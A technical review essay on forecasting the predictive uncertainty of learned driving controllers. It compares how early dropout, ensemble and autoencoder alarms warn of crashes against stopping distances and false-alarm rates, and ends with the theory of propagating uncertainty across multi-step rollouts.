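# Forecasting predictive uncertainty to warn of failures in high-speed control

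## Warning time and uncertainty in high-speed control

Forecasting predictive uncertainty means estimating, moments ahead, how unreliable a learned model's output will become. In fast vehicles, the purpose is to raise an alarm while there is still time to act. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands and learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following hand-written rules. It may drive well on roads like those in its training data but fail on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything it was trained on, such as a mattress in the lane. Engineers therefore often add a failure detector, which monitors the controller as it runs and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The alarm triggers braking or a handover to a fallback controller or human driver.

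The running example is a small truck described by Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) in *AutoRally*. It is one fifth of full size, about a metre long and almost 22 kg, with cameras and computing on board and a top speed of 90 km/h. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, used the simulator for that vehicle. They trained a network to steer at 5 m/s from a single camera's images by imitating an expert controller. The expert used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out only its first part. It planned the next two seconds of steering, followed that plan for a fiftieth of a second, and then planned again. Whenever the network's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert took over the steering. This worked in the simulator, but Lee and colleagues noted that the uncertainty rose later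 than they wanted, and they suggested recurrent or generative models to forecast it. Whether such models warn early enough depends on what the uncertainty measures and how much warning is needed.

### What the uncertainty of a network measures

One-step uncertainty is a model's estimate, computed from the current input, of the uncertainty in its current output or in its prediction of the next state. For example, a steering network might output two degrees left, plus or minus half a degree, on a clear stretch of track, but the same angle plus or minus ten degrees when an unfamiliar box is in view.

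Part of predictive uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data and more data would reduce it. A network trained only in daylight, for example, has high epistemic uncertainty at night. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or unobserved causes. More data of the same kind would not reduce it, just as more photographs of wet roads would not reveal whether a particular wet patch is ice. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the sensors available. Lee and colleagues point out that unlimited sensing would eliminate aleatoric uncertainty. A sensor that measured grip, for instance, would give a model the data it needs to learn to recognize the ice.

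Monte Carlo dropout estimates the epistemic part by running a network many times with randomly disabled units and reading the spread of outputs as uncertainty. For a network with two layers, input x, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, bias b and activation function φ, one pass computes

ŷ = W₂ diag(z₂) φ(W₁ diag(z₁) x + b),

where z₁ and z₂ are random vectors of zeros and ones, drawn afresh each time. If twenty passes over one camera frame all steer two to three degrees left, the spread is small. If ten steer left of the box and ten steer right, it is large. An ensemble gets at the same quantity with several networks trained separately on the same task: five steering networks may agree on every bend of the training track and point in five directions at a fallen tree.

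For the aleatoric part Lee and colleagues gave their network a second output, σ², and trained it to minimise

‖y − μ‖²/σ² + log σ²,

where μ is the predicted steering angle and y the expert's. A large σ² discounts the error but raises the second term. If training cannot bring the squared error below some value e², the sum is smallest at σ² = e², so the second output settles at the size of the mistakes that remain.

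Bao, Yu and Kong (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning*, separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a network that predicts crashes from dashboard video. If pass i through the network gives an accident probability pᵢ, the aleatoric part reduces to the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the epistemic part to the variance of the pᵢ. An average collision probability of one half for a cyclist near a junction can therefore reflect either kind of uncertainty. If every pass gives one half, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is zero, because the passes agree that both outcomes are equally likely. If half the passes give 0 and half give 1, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 0.25, because the passes disagree.

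A network's estimate of any of these numbers can be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives a 10% chance of leaving the lane, the car should leave it about one time in ten. Engineers can correct a poorly calibrated model afterwards, for instance with conformal prediction, which sets the size of prediction regions from held-out errors. Calibration is needed to set an alarm's threshold from a stated risk. It is not needed if the threshold is tuned on recorded runs, because the numbers then only have to be higher before failures than at other times.

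A program can predict further ahead by applying a model repeatedly to its own output. This produces a rollout, or predicted future. For example, a model can use a car's position and steering angle to predict its position 0.1 s later, then use that prediction to predict the next position, reaching a horizon of two seconds after twenty steps. Propagated uncertainty is the uncertainty about states several steps ahead that results from feeding uncertain predictions back into the model. One simple way to estimate it is to draw a hundred rollouts at random and measure how far the predicted cars spread across the road.

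### How early an alarm must sound

Suppose that a vehicle is travelling at speed v when the alarm sounds. During the reaction time t_r, while the computer finishes its work and the brakes engage, it continues at v and covers v t_r. It then slows at a constant rate a. It needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and covers v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v t_r + v²/(2a).

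Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the failure it announces. The failure here is the crash that would follow if nobody intervened and the speed stayed the same, so the required lead time is d divided by v:

t_r + v/(2a).

The car takes longer than this to come to rest, t_r + v/a, because it slows on the way. With an assumed delay of 0.1 s and braking of 5 m/s² the formulas give these values:

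| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Required lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 3 m | 0.6 s |
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 10 m | 11 m | 1.1 s |
| 20 m/s | 2 m | 40 m | 42 m | 2.1 s |

The braking figure depends on the ground. On a loose surface that allows only 2.5 m/s² of deceleration, the car already needs 21 m and 2.1 s at 10 m/s.

The assumed delay is close to delays measured on fast robots. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) flew a drone through forests with a learned controller and measured 41.6 ms from sensor reading to plan on the onboard computer. A camera at 15 frames a second, as in their simulations, can add 66 ms. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) report 75 ms from the first detection of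 an obstacle to the command to avoid it. Most of that time was the wait between first tracking the obstacle and triggering the manoeuvre, which had a median of 61 ms, while processing a radar frame took under 14 ms. An uncertainty alarm has a similar wait, because the estimate must climb from its normal level to the threshold, which uses up lead time before t_r begins.

Monte Carlo dropout can also lengthen t_r. A single pass through the network took 38.9 ms on the drone's computer. Ten sequential passes through a network of that size would take about 0.39 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels nearly 8 m. Lee and colleagues listed faster sampling as an open problem.

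Computing time matters less as speed increases. This 0.1 s delay is a sixth of the required lead time at 5 m/s but about a twentieth at 20 m/s, where halving it would save 0.05 s out of 2.1 s.

Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that swerves instead of braking. It holds its forward speed, because it is meant to reach its target as soon as possible, and escapes a static obstacle by accelerating sideways. In the form that Mandaokar and Rinner use, the highest safe speed is

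v_max = R / (t + 2√(r/a)),

where R is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle, t the delay, r the sideways clearance and a the sideways acceleration. The term 2√(r/a) is the time the robot takes to move aside and come to rest there. For a detection range of 2 m, a clearance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², a single ordinary camera with a delay of 26 ms allows 3.38 m/s. An event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, has a delay of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. Cutting the delay by almost three quarters thus buys about 3% more speed, whereas doubling the detection range would double the speed.

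Loquercio and colleagues also accounted for the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, about 0.125 s. For a pole in the flight path and a range of 6 m, they calculated speed limits between 12.0 and 13.5 m/s, depending on the method's processing delay, with the highest limit for their own controller. Given perfect depth images, that controller avoided the pole in every trial up to 7 m/s but in only 60% of trials at 10 m/s. They attributed the decline to imperfect network predictions at speeds where one wrong command can cause a crash. The failures began well below the speed at which avoiding the pole becomes physically impossible, so a warning based on the network's own uncertainty would have to prove useful between those two speeds.

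Sensor range also limits warning time. *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation* (Kelly, 1994) lists resolving the smallest dangerous obstacle among the things a fast vehicle must do to guarantee its own safety. If a car's camera first detects an obstacle 6 m away, the car will reach it in 1.2 s at 5 m/s and in 0.3 s at 20 m/s. Under the braking assumptions above, the car can stop in time only at speeds up to about 7 m/s. A forecast can warn earlier only by using evidence other than the obstacle itself, such as the brake lights of the cars ahead.

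### Three different questions about uncertainty

One-step uncertainty indicates whether the controller is unsure now, based on the current image. The controller can be unsure even when nothing is about to go wrong, such as when an odd shadow falls across an empty road.

Propagated uncertainty is the relevant measure of how uncertain the vehicle's future state is, and it can be large even when the controller's choice of command is certain. For example, a car may enter a polished bend that it has driven a thousand times, with the right steering angle, and still either hold the road or slide. An alarm also needs a definition of failure, because the spread of predicted states does not measure danger. A spread of a metre either way is harmless on an empty airfield but means a crash if the car is between two walls. A rollout may also show, with hardly any spread, that the car will hit a wall.

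To warn that a vehicle is heading into situations its controller does not know, a system has to forecast the controller's epistemic uncertainty at the states it will reach. For example, a controller trained without tunnels may be driving a car along a familiar straight road that leads into one. The current command is not in doubt, and a rollout can predict the car's position two seconds ahead to within a few decimetres, but the controller will soon receive images it cannot handle. To warn of this, a model has to predict what the camera will show from the few dark pixels where the tunnel mouth is now visible, and a detector has to recognise that the prediction is unlike the training data. If the predictive model has also never encountered a tunnel, it may predict ordinary road, in which case the forecast looks familiar and the detector raises no alarm.

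The new obstacle in Lee and colleagues' simulator posed this last problem. Rollouts that spread only because of bumps and steering noise would not have warned of it. They would also have had to account for the model's uncertainty about the obstacle.

### What makes a comparison of alarms fair

An alarm that always sounds gives the longest possible warning, such as thirty seconds in a run that crashes after thirty seconds. But it also sounds throughout every safe run, so it can't help predict which runs will crash, and obeying it means that the learned controller never drives. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they used an algorithm to choose the threshold. Because the expert drives better than the network, a naive reward pushes the threshold to zero, which gives the expert control immediately. They therefore added a reward for every time step in which the network stayed in control.

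A lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe runs, or of safe time windows, in which an alarm sounds. The two units can give very different rates. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per half-second window sounds about twelve times in a safe ten-minute drive, so its rate per drive may be close to 100%.

Research on accident anticipation, the prediction of crashes from dashboard video, commonly measures warning time as the mean time-to-accident, which is the average time from the first frame with a risk score above a threshold to the crash. *VAGNet* (2026) reports it alongside average precision and treats a larger value as better early warning. But Bao and colleagues average it over a range of thresholds, and at a low enough threshold almost any frame sets off the alarm. They caution that a model with many false positives can reach very long times,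 which are meaningless unless precision is also high.

*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much warning time is inflated when false alarms are not limited. On a large collection of crash videos, the paper's model warned 1.59 s ahead on average with no limit on false alarms. With the same network and videos, the average fell to 0.86 s when the false-alarm rate, measured on the safe clips before any danger appears, was capped at 10%, and to 0.44 s when it was capped at 1%. According to the braking table, 1.59 s is enough warning for a car at 10 m/s, 0.86 s is enough only at 5 m/s, and 0.44 s is too short at either speed.

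Zhao and colleagues also count an alarm as false if it precedes the first sign of danger visible to human annotators, reasoning that it has no causal link to the later crash. This rule is sound for weeding out lucky alarms, but it would also penalise a forecast based on evidence the annotators missed. Zhao and colleagues found some of the annotations too early and others too late.

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, score the whole risk curve instead. Their score is (1 − s_pre + s_post)/2, where s_pre is the average risk before the first visible sign and s_post is the average after it. A perfect detector scores 1, while an alarm stuck at full risk and one stuck at zero both score 0.5. The score therefore separates useless alarms from good ones, but it combines how early an alarm responds and how well it avoids false alarms in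 one number, and it doesn't measure whether a particular car had time to stop.

To compare a forecast with a one-step estimate, an experimenter should set both to the same false-alarm rate, in the same unit, and measure lead time with missed failures counted as zero. Both should be tested at the same speed, because 1.1 s of warning is enough at 10 m/s but only about half of what a car needs at 20 m/s. They should also have the same sensor input. Lee and colleagues' expert had the full state of the vehicle while the network had only a camera image, and a forecast with the expert's information would beat a camera-only estimate for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Even under matched conditions, the mean lead time can mislead. If half the warnings come 0.2 s ahead and half 2.0 s ahead, the mean is 1.1 s, but a car at 10 m/s that relies on braking still crashes in half the cases.

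## Experiments on how early one-step uncertainty warns

Published lead times for one-step uncertainty range from zero to more than seven seconds. In most of the experiments, a network steers a car from camera images, the car runs into trouble, and the experimenters check when the uncertainty passed a threshold. The experiments differ in the kind of trouble, the threshold and how they score alarms, and these choices affect the lead time at least as much as the method of estimating uncertainty does.

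### An unfamiliar object on the track

Lee and colleagues' 2018 simulation used DropoutVGG, a version of the standard image-recognition network VGG Net with dropout added. They trained it to steer from colour images of 80 by 160 pixels on a track without obstacles. In the tests, an unfamiliar obstacle came into view.

Lee and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to set the uncertainty threshold for handing control to the expert. The algorithm draws several thresholds from a normal distribution and tries each in a simulated run. The network drives until the disturbance occurs, then keeps control for as long as its uncertainty stays below the threshold. The threshold scores one point for each time step the network is in control from the disturbance onwards, plus T points if the run ends safely, where T is the maximum number of steps in a run. The algorithm then fits a new normal distribution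 to the best-scoring thresholds and repeats the process.

A failed run can't collect more than T points, so safety comes first, but among safe runs the latest handover scores highest. If handovers 10 and 30 steps after the obstacle appears both prevent a crash, the later one earns 20 more points. The search therefore favours the highest threshold that still leaves the expert time to recover, which makes the alarm later than necessary. The search also doesn't account for uncertainty before the disturbance, so the chosen threshold may cause false alarms on an empty track.

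The expert took control in time to avoid the obstacle, but Lee and colleagues wrote that the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". They did not give a distance or a time. Another of their experiments suggested a cause. When a similar network balanced a pole on a cart using only images, its uncertainty grew with the size of new objects pasted into the picture.

The group's next paper, *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control* (Lee, Zakharov and colleagues, 2019), measured the delay in the earlier system's alarms. It reported that the alarms came so close to new obstacles that they led to aggressive manoeuvres and eventually accidents. Lee and colleagues attributed the late alarms to how little of the image a distant obstacle fills.

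Their remedy, PAPC, uses two networks. The first, trained on the expert's planned paths projected into the camera image, predicts the car's path as a curve across that image. The program picks four points along the curve and crops a 32-by-32-pixel window around the farthest. It also crops three larger windows that include the nearer points and shrinks them to the same size, which loses detail. The second network computes the steering angle from the four stacked windows. It makes 25 dropout passes per image and is fast enough to process 20 images a second.

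The smallest window holds 1,024 of the image's 8,192 pixels, so a distant obstacle inside it fills eight times as large a share of the window as of the whole image. PAPC achieved this gain with images of 64 by 128 pixels, a lower resolution than DropoutVGG had used in 2018.

The car made an emergency stop when the variance of the steering outputs passed a threshold between 3 and 10 times the largest value seen in normal driving. Lee and colleagues used only the epistemic part of this variance, because the aleatoric part changed little when an obstacle appeared. They did 100 simulated runs with five obstacles. On the real AutoRally vehicle, they ran ten trials per object with each network. The table gives the average distance to the obstacle in metres when the alarm sounded, with the minimum and maximum in brackets.

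| Obstacle | DropoutVGG | PAPC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | 0.39 (0.37–0.42) | 6.87 (4.28–9.22) |
| Simulation 2 | 2.54 (2.20–2.86) | 5.48 (4.81–6.25) |
| Simulation 3 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 7.25 (6.80–7.83) |
| Simulation 4 | 2.25 (2.12–2.44) | 6.87 (7.62–8.33) |
| Simulation 5 | 2.06 (1.28–2.44) | 7.51 (6.55–8.17) |
| Real car 1 | 0.63 (0.00–2.51) | 10.56 (10.58–14.96) |
| Real car 2 | 0.26 (0.00–1.29) | 12.55 (6.91–14.63) |
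| Real car 3 | 0.67 (0.00–4.11) | 10.09 (6.17–13.25) |

Two of the published PAPC entries must be wrong, because the average is below the minimum. The average for the fourth simulated obstacle, 6.87 m, is identical to the average for the first, which suggests a copying error. If the minimum and maximum are correct, the true average is between 7.62 and 8.33 m. For the first object on the real car, the average is only 2 cm below the minimum. Neither error changes the comparison, because for each obstacle every PAPC figure exceeds every DropoutVGG figure.

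At 5 m/s, the speed of the 2018 simulation, a car needs about 3 m to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. DropoutVGG's detection distance was shorter than that in every simulated run, while PAPC's shortest, 4.28 m, would have been enough. PAPC's average warning times in simulation were 1.1 to 1.5 s, compared with at most 0.5 s for DropoutVGG. Doubling the speed to 10 m/s would remove most of this improvement, because the car would then need 11 m to stop. None of PAPC's simulated detections reached that distance, and on the real car only one of the three averages did.

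PAPC also missed two objects, a beer can in the simulator and a detergent container on the real track. The smallest window covered both, but the variance gave no usable signal. Lee and colleagues argue that these objects looked too much like the training images and that, by the time the car was close, the window had moved past them. They expect that more windows with a smaller central one would catch such objects, but this would require faster hardware. Every PAPC minimum in the table is above 4 m, so the averages exclude these misses. Including the can as a sixth simulated obstacle at 0 m would lower the mean over obstacles from 6.8 to 5.7 m.

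In 2018 the group had proposed to fix the late alarm by propagating uncertainty into the future. PAPC instead predicts the car's path only to decide which parts of the current image to examine, and its uncertainty is still about the current steering command. At least part of the delay therefore came from perception and could be fixed with a one-step estimate. It is unclear how much, because PAPC also changed the network's structure and removed the background. The network's internal activations do support the explanation, since the smallest window responded more strongly to the new object than to the edge of the track, and the larger windows did the opposite.

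The 2019 experiments measured distances but not a false-alarm rate. A threshold of at least three times the normal maximum prevents false alarms on the runs that supplied the maximum, but new shadows or puddles on a track could still trigger them. To show that forecasting adds anything, a recurrent or generative forecast would have to warn earlier than PAPC, not just DropoutVGG, at the same false-alarm rate.

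### Poor steering and bad weather

Warnings are much longer in experiments where no object appears suddenly. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied networks that crashed because of their own steering errors. The networks drove at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s) in a simulator from the online school Udacity. The better network crashed up to once per lap on average.

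That network chose among 200 steering angles a quarter of a degree apart. Michelmore and colleagues ran each image through it 128 times with dropout and computed the mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree:

I = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities that pass i assigns to the steering angles, p̄ is the average over all passes, and H is the entropy, which is zero when one angle has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Like the epistemic part of the crash probability described earlier, the mutual information I is zero when all passes agree and grows when passes are confident but disagree. On 200 images labelled by hand as safe or unsafe, it worked better than the variance of a network that outputs the angle directly. The area under the curve of true against false positives was 0.77 for mutual information and 0.64 for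 the variance, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Mutual information peaked most distinctly between 1.17 and 5.17 s before a crash. In the five crashes listed individually, it first passed a threshold 3.5 to 7.5 s ahead. A car at 6.7 m/s needs about 0.8 s of warning, so even the shortest of these would be enough. The difficulty is the false-alarm rate. Results were best for crashes three seconds away, where a threshold of 0.501 caught 73% of crashes but also triggered alarms in 28% of the safe half-second windows.

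If such alarms occurred independently, at least one would sound in 96% of safe five-second stretches. Neighbouring frames are alike, so the true figure is lower, but a threshold crossing seven seconds before a crash could easily be a false alarm. The peaks are also easier to identify afterwards than while driving. In the fourth crash, the signal first passed the threshold 6.5 s before the crash and peaked 1.17 s before it, and a system monitoring the signal live could not have determined that the peak was still to come. Michelmore and colleagues called their results preliminary and left higher speeds to future work.

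Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) reported in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a tool called SelfOracle gave signals up to six seconds before a failure. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The rebuilding error is larger for unfamiliar images, so it indicates how much the current image differs from the training data. SelfOracle therefore tests for out-of-distribution inputs rather than estimating how unsure the steering network is, but like one-step uncertainty, its error concerns the present. To set the threshold, the tool fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving and picks the value that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, should exceed.

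The test comprised 72 simulations at up to 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with three steering networks on three tracks. Rain, snow, fog and darkness grew and faded over 60 s. A failure meant leaving the road or hitting something, and an alarm counted as correct if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best version caught 77% of failures, with false alarms in 12% of safe windows in altered conditions and 4.6% of windows in normal conditions. A stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rates to 5% in altered conditions and 0.2% in normal ones, but caught only 56% of failures. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, which does not match the 4.6% in its results.

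In bad weather, a false-alarm rate of 12% per three-second window means a false alarm about every 25 s. At the looser threshold, 405 of the 1,432 alarms came before a failure.

The six-second figure comes from moving the scored window further from the failure. SelfOracle's performance hardly fell, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They attribute this to the tracks, which nearly always contained a fairly high level of anomaly that increased smoothly by design, and they advise caution. When a car slid off a foggy road, for example, the fog was already there six seconds earlier. The alarm correctly detected unusual conditions, but it gave little indication of whether or when the car would fail.

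*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on 265 failures in the same simulator, again at 30 mph. The failures came from driving in extreme weather, driving in milder weather, and driving in sunshine with networks that had deliberate training faults. For each method, Grewal and colleagues checked whether the highest uncertainty in a short window passed a threshold one, two or three seconds before the failure. The table gives the share of failures caught, averaged over the three kinds, and the precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

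| Method | Caught 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Precision 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |

A car at 30 mph needs about 1.4 s to avoid a collision by braking, so a warning one second ahead is too late and the two-second results are the relevant ones. Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. Ensembles were also faster to sample. On a desktop processor that ran the networks in parallel, five networks took 2.5 ms per image, compared with 13.6 ms for 32 dropout passes.

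These results favour ensembles, though Grewal and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates. They gave each method the threshold that worked best for it on the test failures, which overstates how well they all perform. Precision also depends on how common failures are, so a detector can have high precision on a test set with many failures and still raise far too many false alarms in ordinary driving, where failures are rare.

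### Why the lead times differ

The choice of uncertainty estimate cannot explain the range of results. Using Monte Carlo dropout, Lee and colleagues got at most half a second of warning on average in their simulator, while Grewal and colleagues got three seconds for 83% of failures.

The type of hazard explains much of it. An obstacle on a familiar track barely changes the image until the car is near, whereas heavy snow changes the whole image long before the car leaves the road. Grewal and colleagues' results show this effect within one study. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 networks caught every failure at one, two and three seconds ahead. In milder weather, it caught every failure at one and two seconds but 70% at three. An alarm that sounds throughout a snowstorm will catch every failure at any lead time, so if the share of failures caught does not fall as lead time increases,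 the alarm may be responding to the conditions rather than to the approaching failure.

For obstacles, geometry delays the signal further. An object's area in the image grows with the inverse square of its distance. If a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, the obstacle's area quadruples in the half second it takes to close from 10 m to 5 m, and quadruples again in the next quarter second. If uncertainty depends on how much of the image looks unfamiliar, it will stay low for most of the approach and then rise sharply when little time is left. PAPC makes uncertainty rise earlier by enlarging the obstacle's share of the input.

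The studies also set their thresholds very differently, so their lead times are not comparable. The cross-entropy search of 2018 rewarded late handovers, and PAPC's threshold was far above the normal range, whereas Michelmore and colleagues accepted false alarms at more than a quarter of safe moments.

The scoring rule can change the measured warning time even when the signal stays the same. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a risk score read from the internal activity of driving networks. The score is a learned prediction of failure rather than an uncertainty estimate, but both kinds of signal have this scoring problem. Lengthening the window in which an alert counts as an early warning raised the measured lead from 0.376 to 0.984 s with the same readout, because the longer window counts alerts further from the event.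 Both values are below the 1.1 s of warning needed to brake at 10 m/s, but the longer window makes the detector appear much closer to meeting that requirement.

### Tests since 2025

The experiments from 2018 to 2024 used networks that turned a camera image into a steering angle, and nearly all of the experiments ran in simulators. Newer tests have used uncertainty in controlling a real racing car and have monitored networks that plan a whole path.

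In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) worked with a driverless car from a student racing competition in which coloured cones mark the track. A random-set network classifies the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right. This type of network can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing that belief among them. It classified 75.5% of test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network.

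The car has no single alarm threshold. Its software scales the requested speed by the entropy of the prediction:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

The entropy of seven classes is at most 2.81 bits, reached when all seven are equally likely, so the software orders a full stop only when the network gives them nearly equal probabilities. When the network misclassified a hard right bend as a medium one, a dangerous error at speed, its entropy averaged 2.45 bits, high enough for the software to cut the speed to 60%.

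On a regular track, the commanded speed followed the planner's requested speed along straights and gentle curves and dropped in tighter or more ambiguous sections, at times almost to zero. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it stayed well below the requested speed for long stretches. These speed traces show that a real car can act on the estimate while driving, but not how long before an error each slowdown began or how many excursions the slowdowns prevented. Some of the near-stops on the regular track may have been unnecessary.

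A graded response reduces how much warning the car needs of later hazards, an advantage that lead time alone would not show. Slowing from 10 to 6 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 11 m to 4.2 m. An early signal that is too unreliable to justify an emergency stop can still justify slowing down, because a false alarm then delays the car only a little.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety monitors for a network that scores candidate paths, and describes encounters in which uncertainty gave no useful warning. In one, animals cross the road and the monitor based on the uncertainty of the scores never triggers. In another, a pedestrian stands in the lane. The uncertainty monitor intervenes only after registering a warning in three consecutive updates, but the warning doesn't last that long and the car hits the pedestrian. A controller that plans around obstacles and a monitor based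 on safe-driving rules both avoid hitting the pedestrian, but neither prevents the collision with the animals.

The two encounters illustrate the advantages of a new system but do not measure how often uncertainty monitors fail. They also show two different problems that can lie behind a late alarm. Requiring three warnings in a row suppresses brief false alarms but reduces lead time, so a more lenient rule might have helped the pedestrian. With the animals, the scores gave no warning. *AutoAgent0*'s own system stopped for them because it checks the proposed path directly instead of waiting for the network's uncertainty to rise.

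*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varies how far ahead a monitor looks when predicting whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. The monitor assesses feasibility rather than a network's uncertainty. At one or two steps, it reacted too late. Longer horizons let it reject a bad course earlier, but in runs without faults its false-rejection rate rose from 1% at one step to 8% at four and 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The success rates in those fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per horizon, so the drop at eight steps may be due to chance. The paper chooses four steps as the best compromise between early detection, false rejections and computing time.

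## What theory says about carrying uncertainty forward

A monitor that looks several steps ahead needs a rule for turning uncertainty about one state into uncertainty about the next. In its general form the rule is

p(xₖ₊₁) = ∫ p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) p(xₖ) dxₖ.

Here xₖ is the state at step k, such as the car's position and speed, and p(xₖ) is its probability distribution. p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) is the one-step model, which includes the command the controller would give in state xₖ. For each state the car might be in, the model gives a distribution over next states. The integral averages these distributions, weighting each by the probability of its starting state. Applying the rule ten times gives the distribution ten steps ahead.

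For most learned models the integral has no exact solution. It does have one for a linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, in which the next state is A xₖ plus noise with covariance Q. A covariance matrix holds the variance of each part of the state and the extent to which the parts vary together. If P(k) is the covariance of the state at step k, then

P(k+1) = A P(k) Aᵀ + Q.

The first term stretches or shrinks the existing uncertainty, and Q adds new uncertainty. If the state is a single number, such as a car's sideways distance from its planned line, the rule becomes P(k+1) = a²P(k) + q, where a is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks in one step. Suppose the position is known exactly at the start and each step adds a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 0.1 m). The table gives the standard deviation in metres for three values of a.

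| Factor a | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.228 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.447 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.522 | 1.452 |

With a factor of 0.9, the controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, and the uncertainty levels off at about 0.23 m, where the corrections remove as much uncertainty as the noise adds. With a factor of 1.1, as in a developing slide, deviations grow by a tenth at each step, so the uncertainty keeps growing. The one-step uncertainty is 0.1 m in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by propagating the uncertainty over more steps.

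The same table shows how sensitive long forecasts are to small model errors. If the true factor is 1.1 and a model has learned 1.0, the spread it predicts after 20 steps is less than a third of the true one. But for a car 0.1 m off its line, the two factors give next-step predictions only 1 cm apart, a difference that is easy to miss when checking a model one step at a time.

### Errors that persist from step to step

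The linear rule assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the previous step. That is reasonable for bumps in the road, but a model's errors tend to repeat. For example, a model that overestimates the grip of a wet road does so at every step of the rollout.

The difference is easiest to see with a = 1, where deviations neither grow nor shrink. The sum of N independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of σ√N because their variances add. If a single error repeats N times instead, the standard deviation of the sum is Nσ. The last column below gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval when the forecaster assumes independence but the error persists.

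| Steps | Independent errors | Persistent error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 34% |

Real errors usually fall in between. If the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the variance after N steps is σ²[N + N(N − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the ten-step standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.44 and cuts the coverage to about 84%. One-step tests can't detect this problem, because one-step errors are the same size whether or not they persist.

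Feedback doesn't remove a persistent error either. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of systems such as

xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + wₖ,

where wₖ is fresh noise and θ is an unknown offset. In one version θ stays constant throughout a trajectory, and in the other the simulation draws a new value at each step. The constant offset produced a much larger spread. Summing the series shows why: in the long run a constant offset shifts the state by 20θ, while redrawn offsets contribute a standard deviation of only about 3.2 times that of θ.

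A monitor that records past errors can at least measure a persistent one. If a car has ended up 0.1 m left of its predicted position in each of the last ten steps, the monitor can correct the next prediction. But recording these errors takes time, and when a car has just driven onto ice, the monitor has no record of how the car behaves there.

### Gaussian-process forecasts

Much of the theory of uncertainty propagation concerns Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process fitted to recorded movements gives a mean prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each state x. The variance is small near the training data and grows with distance from it, so it provides an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

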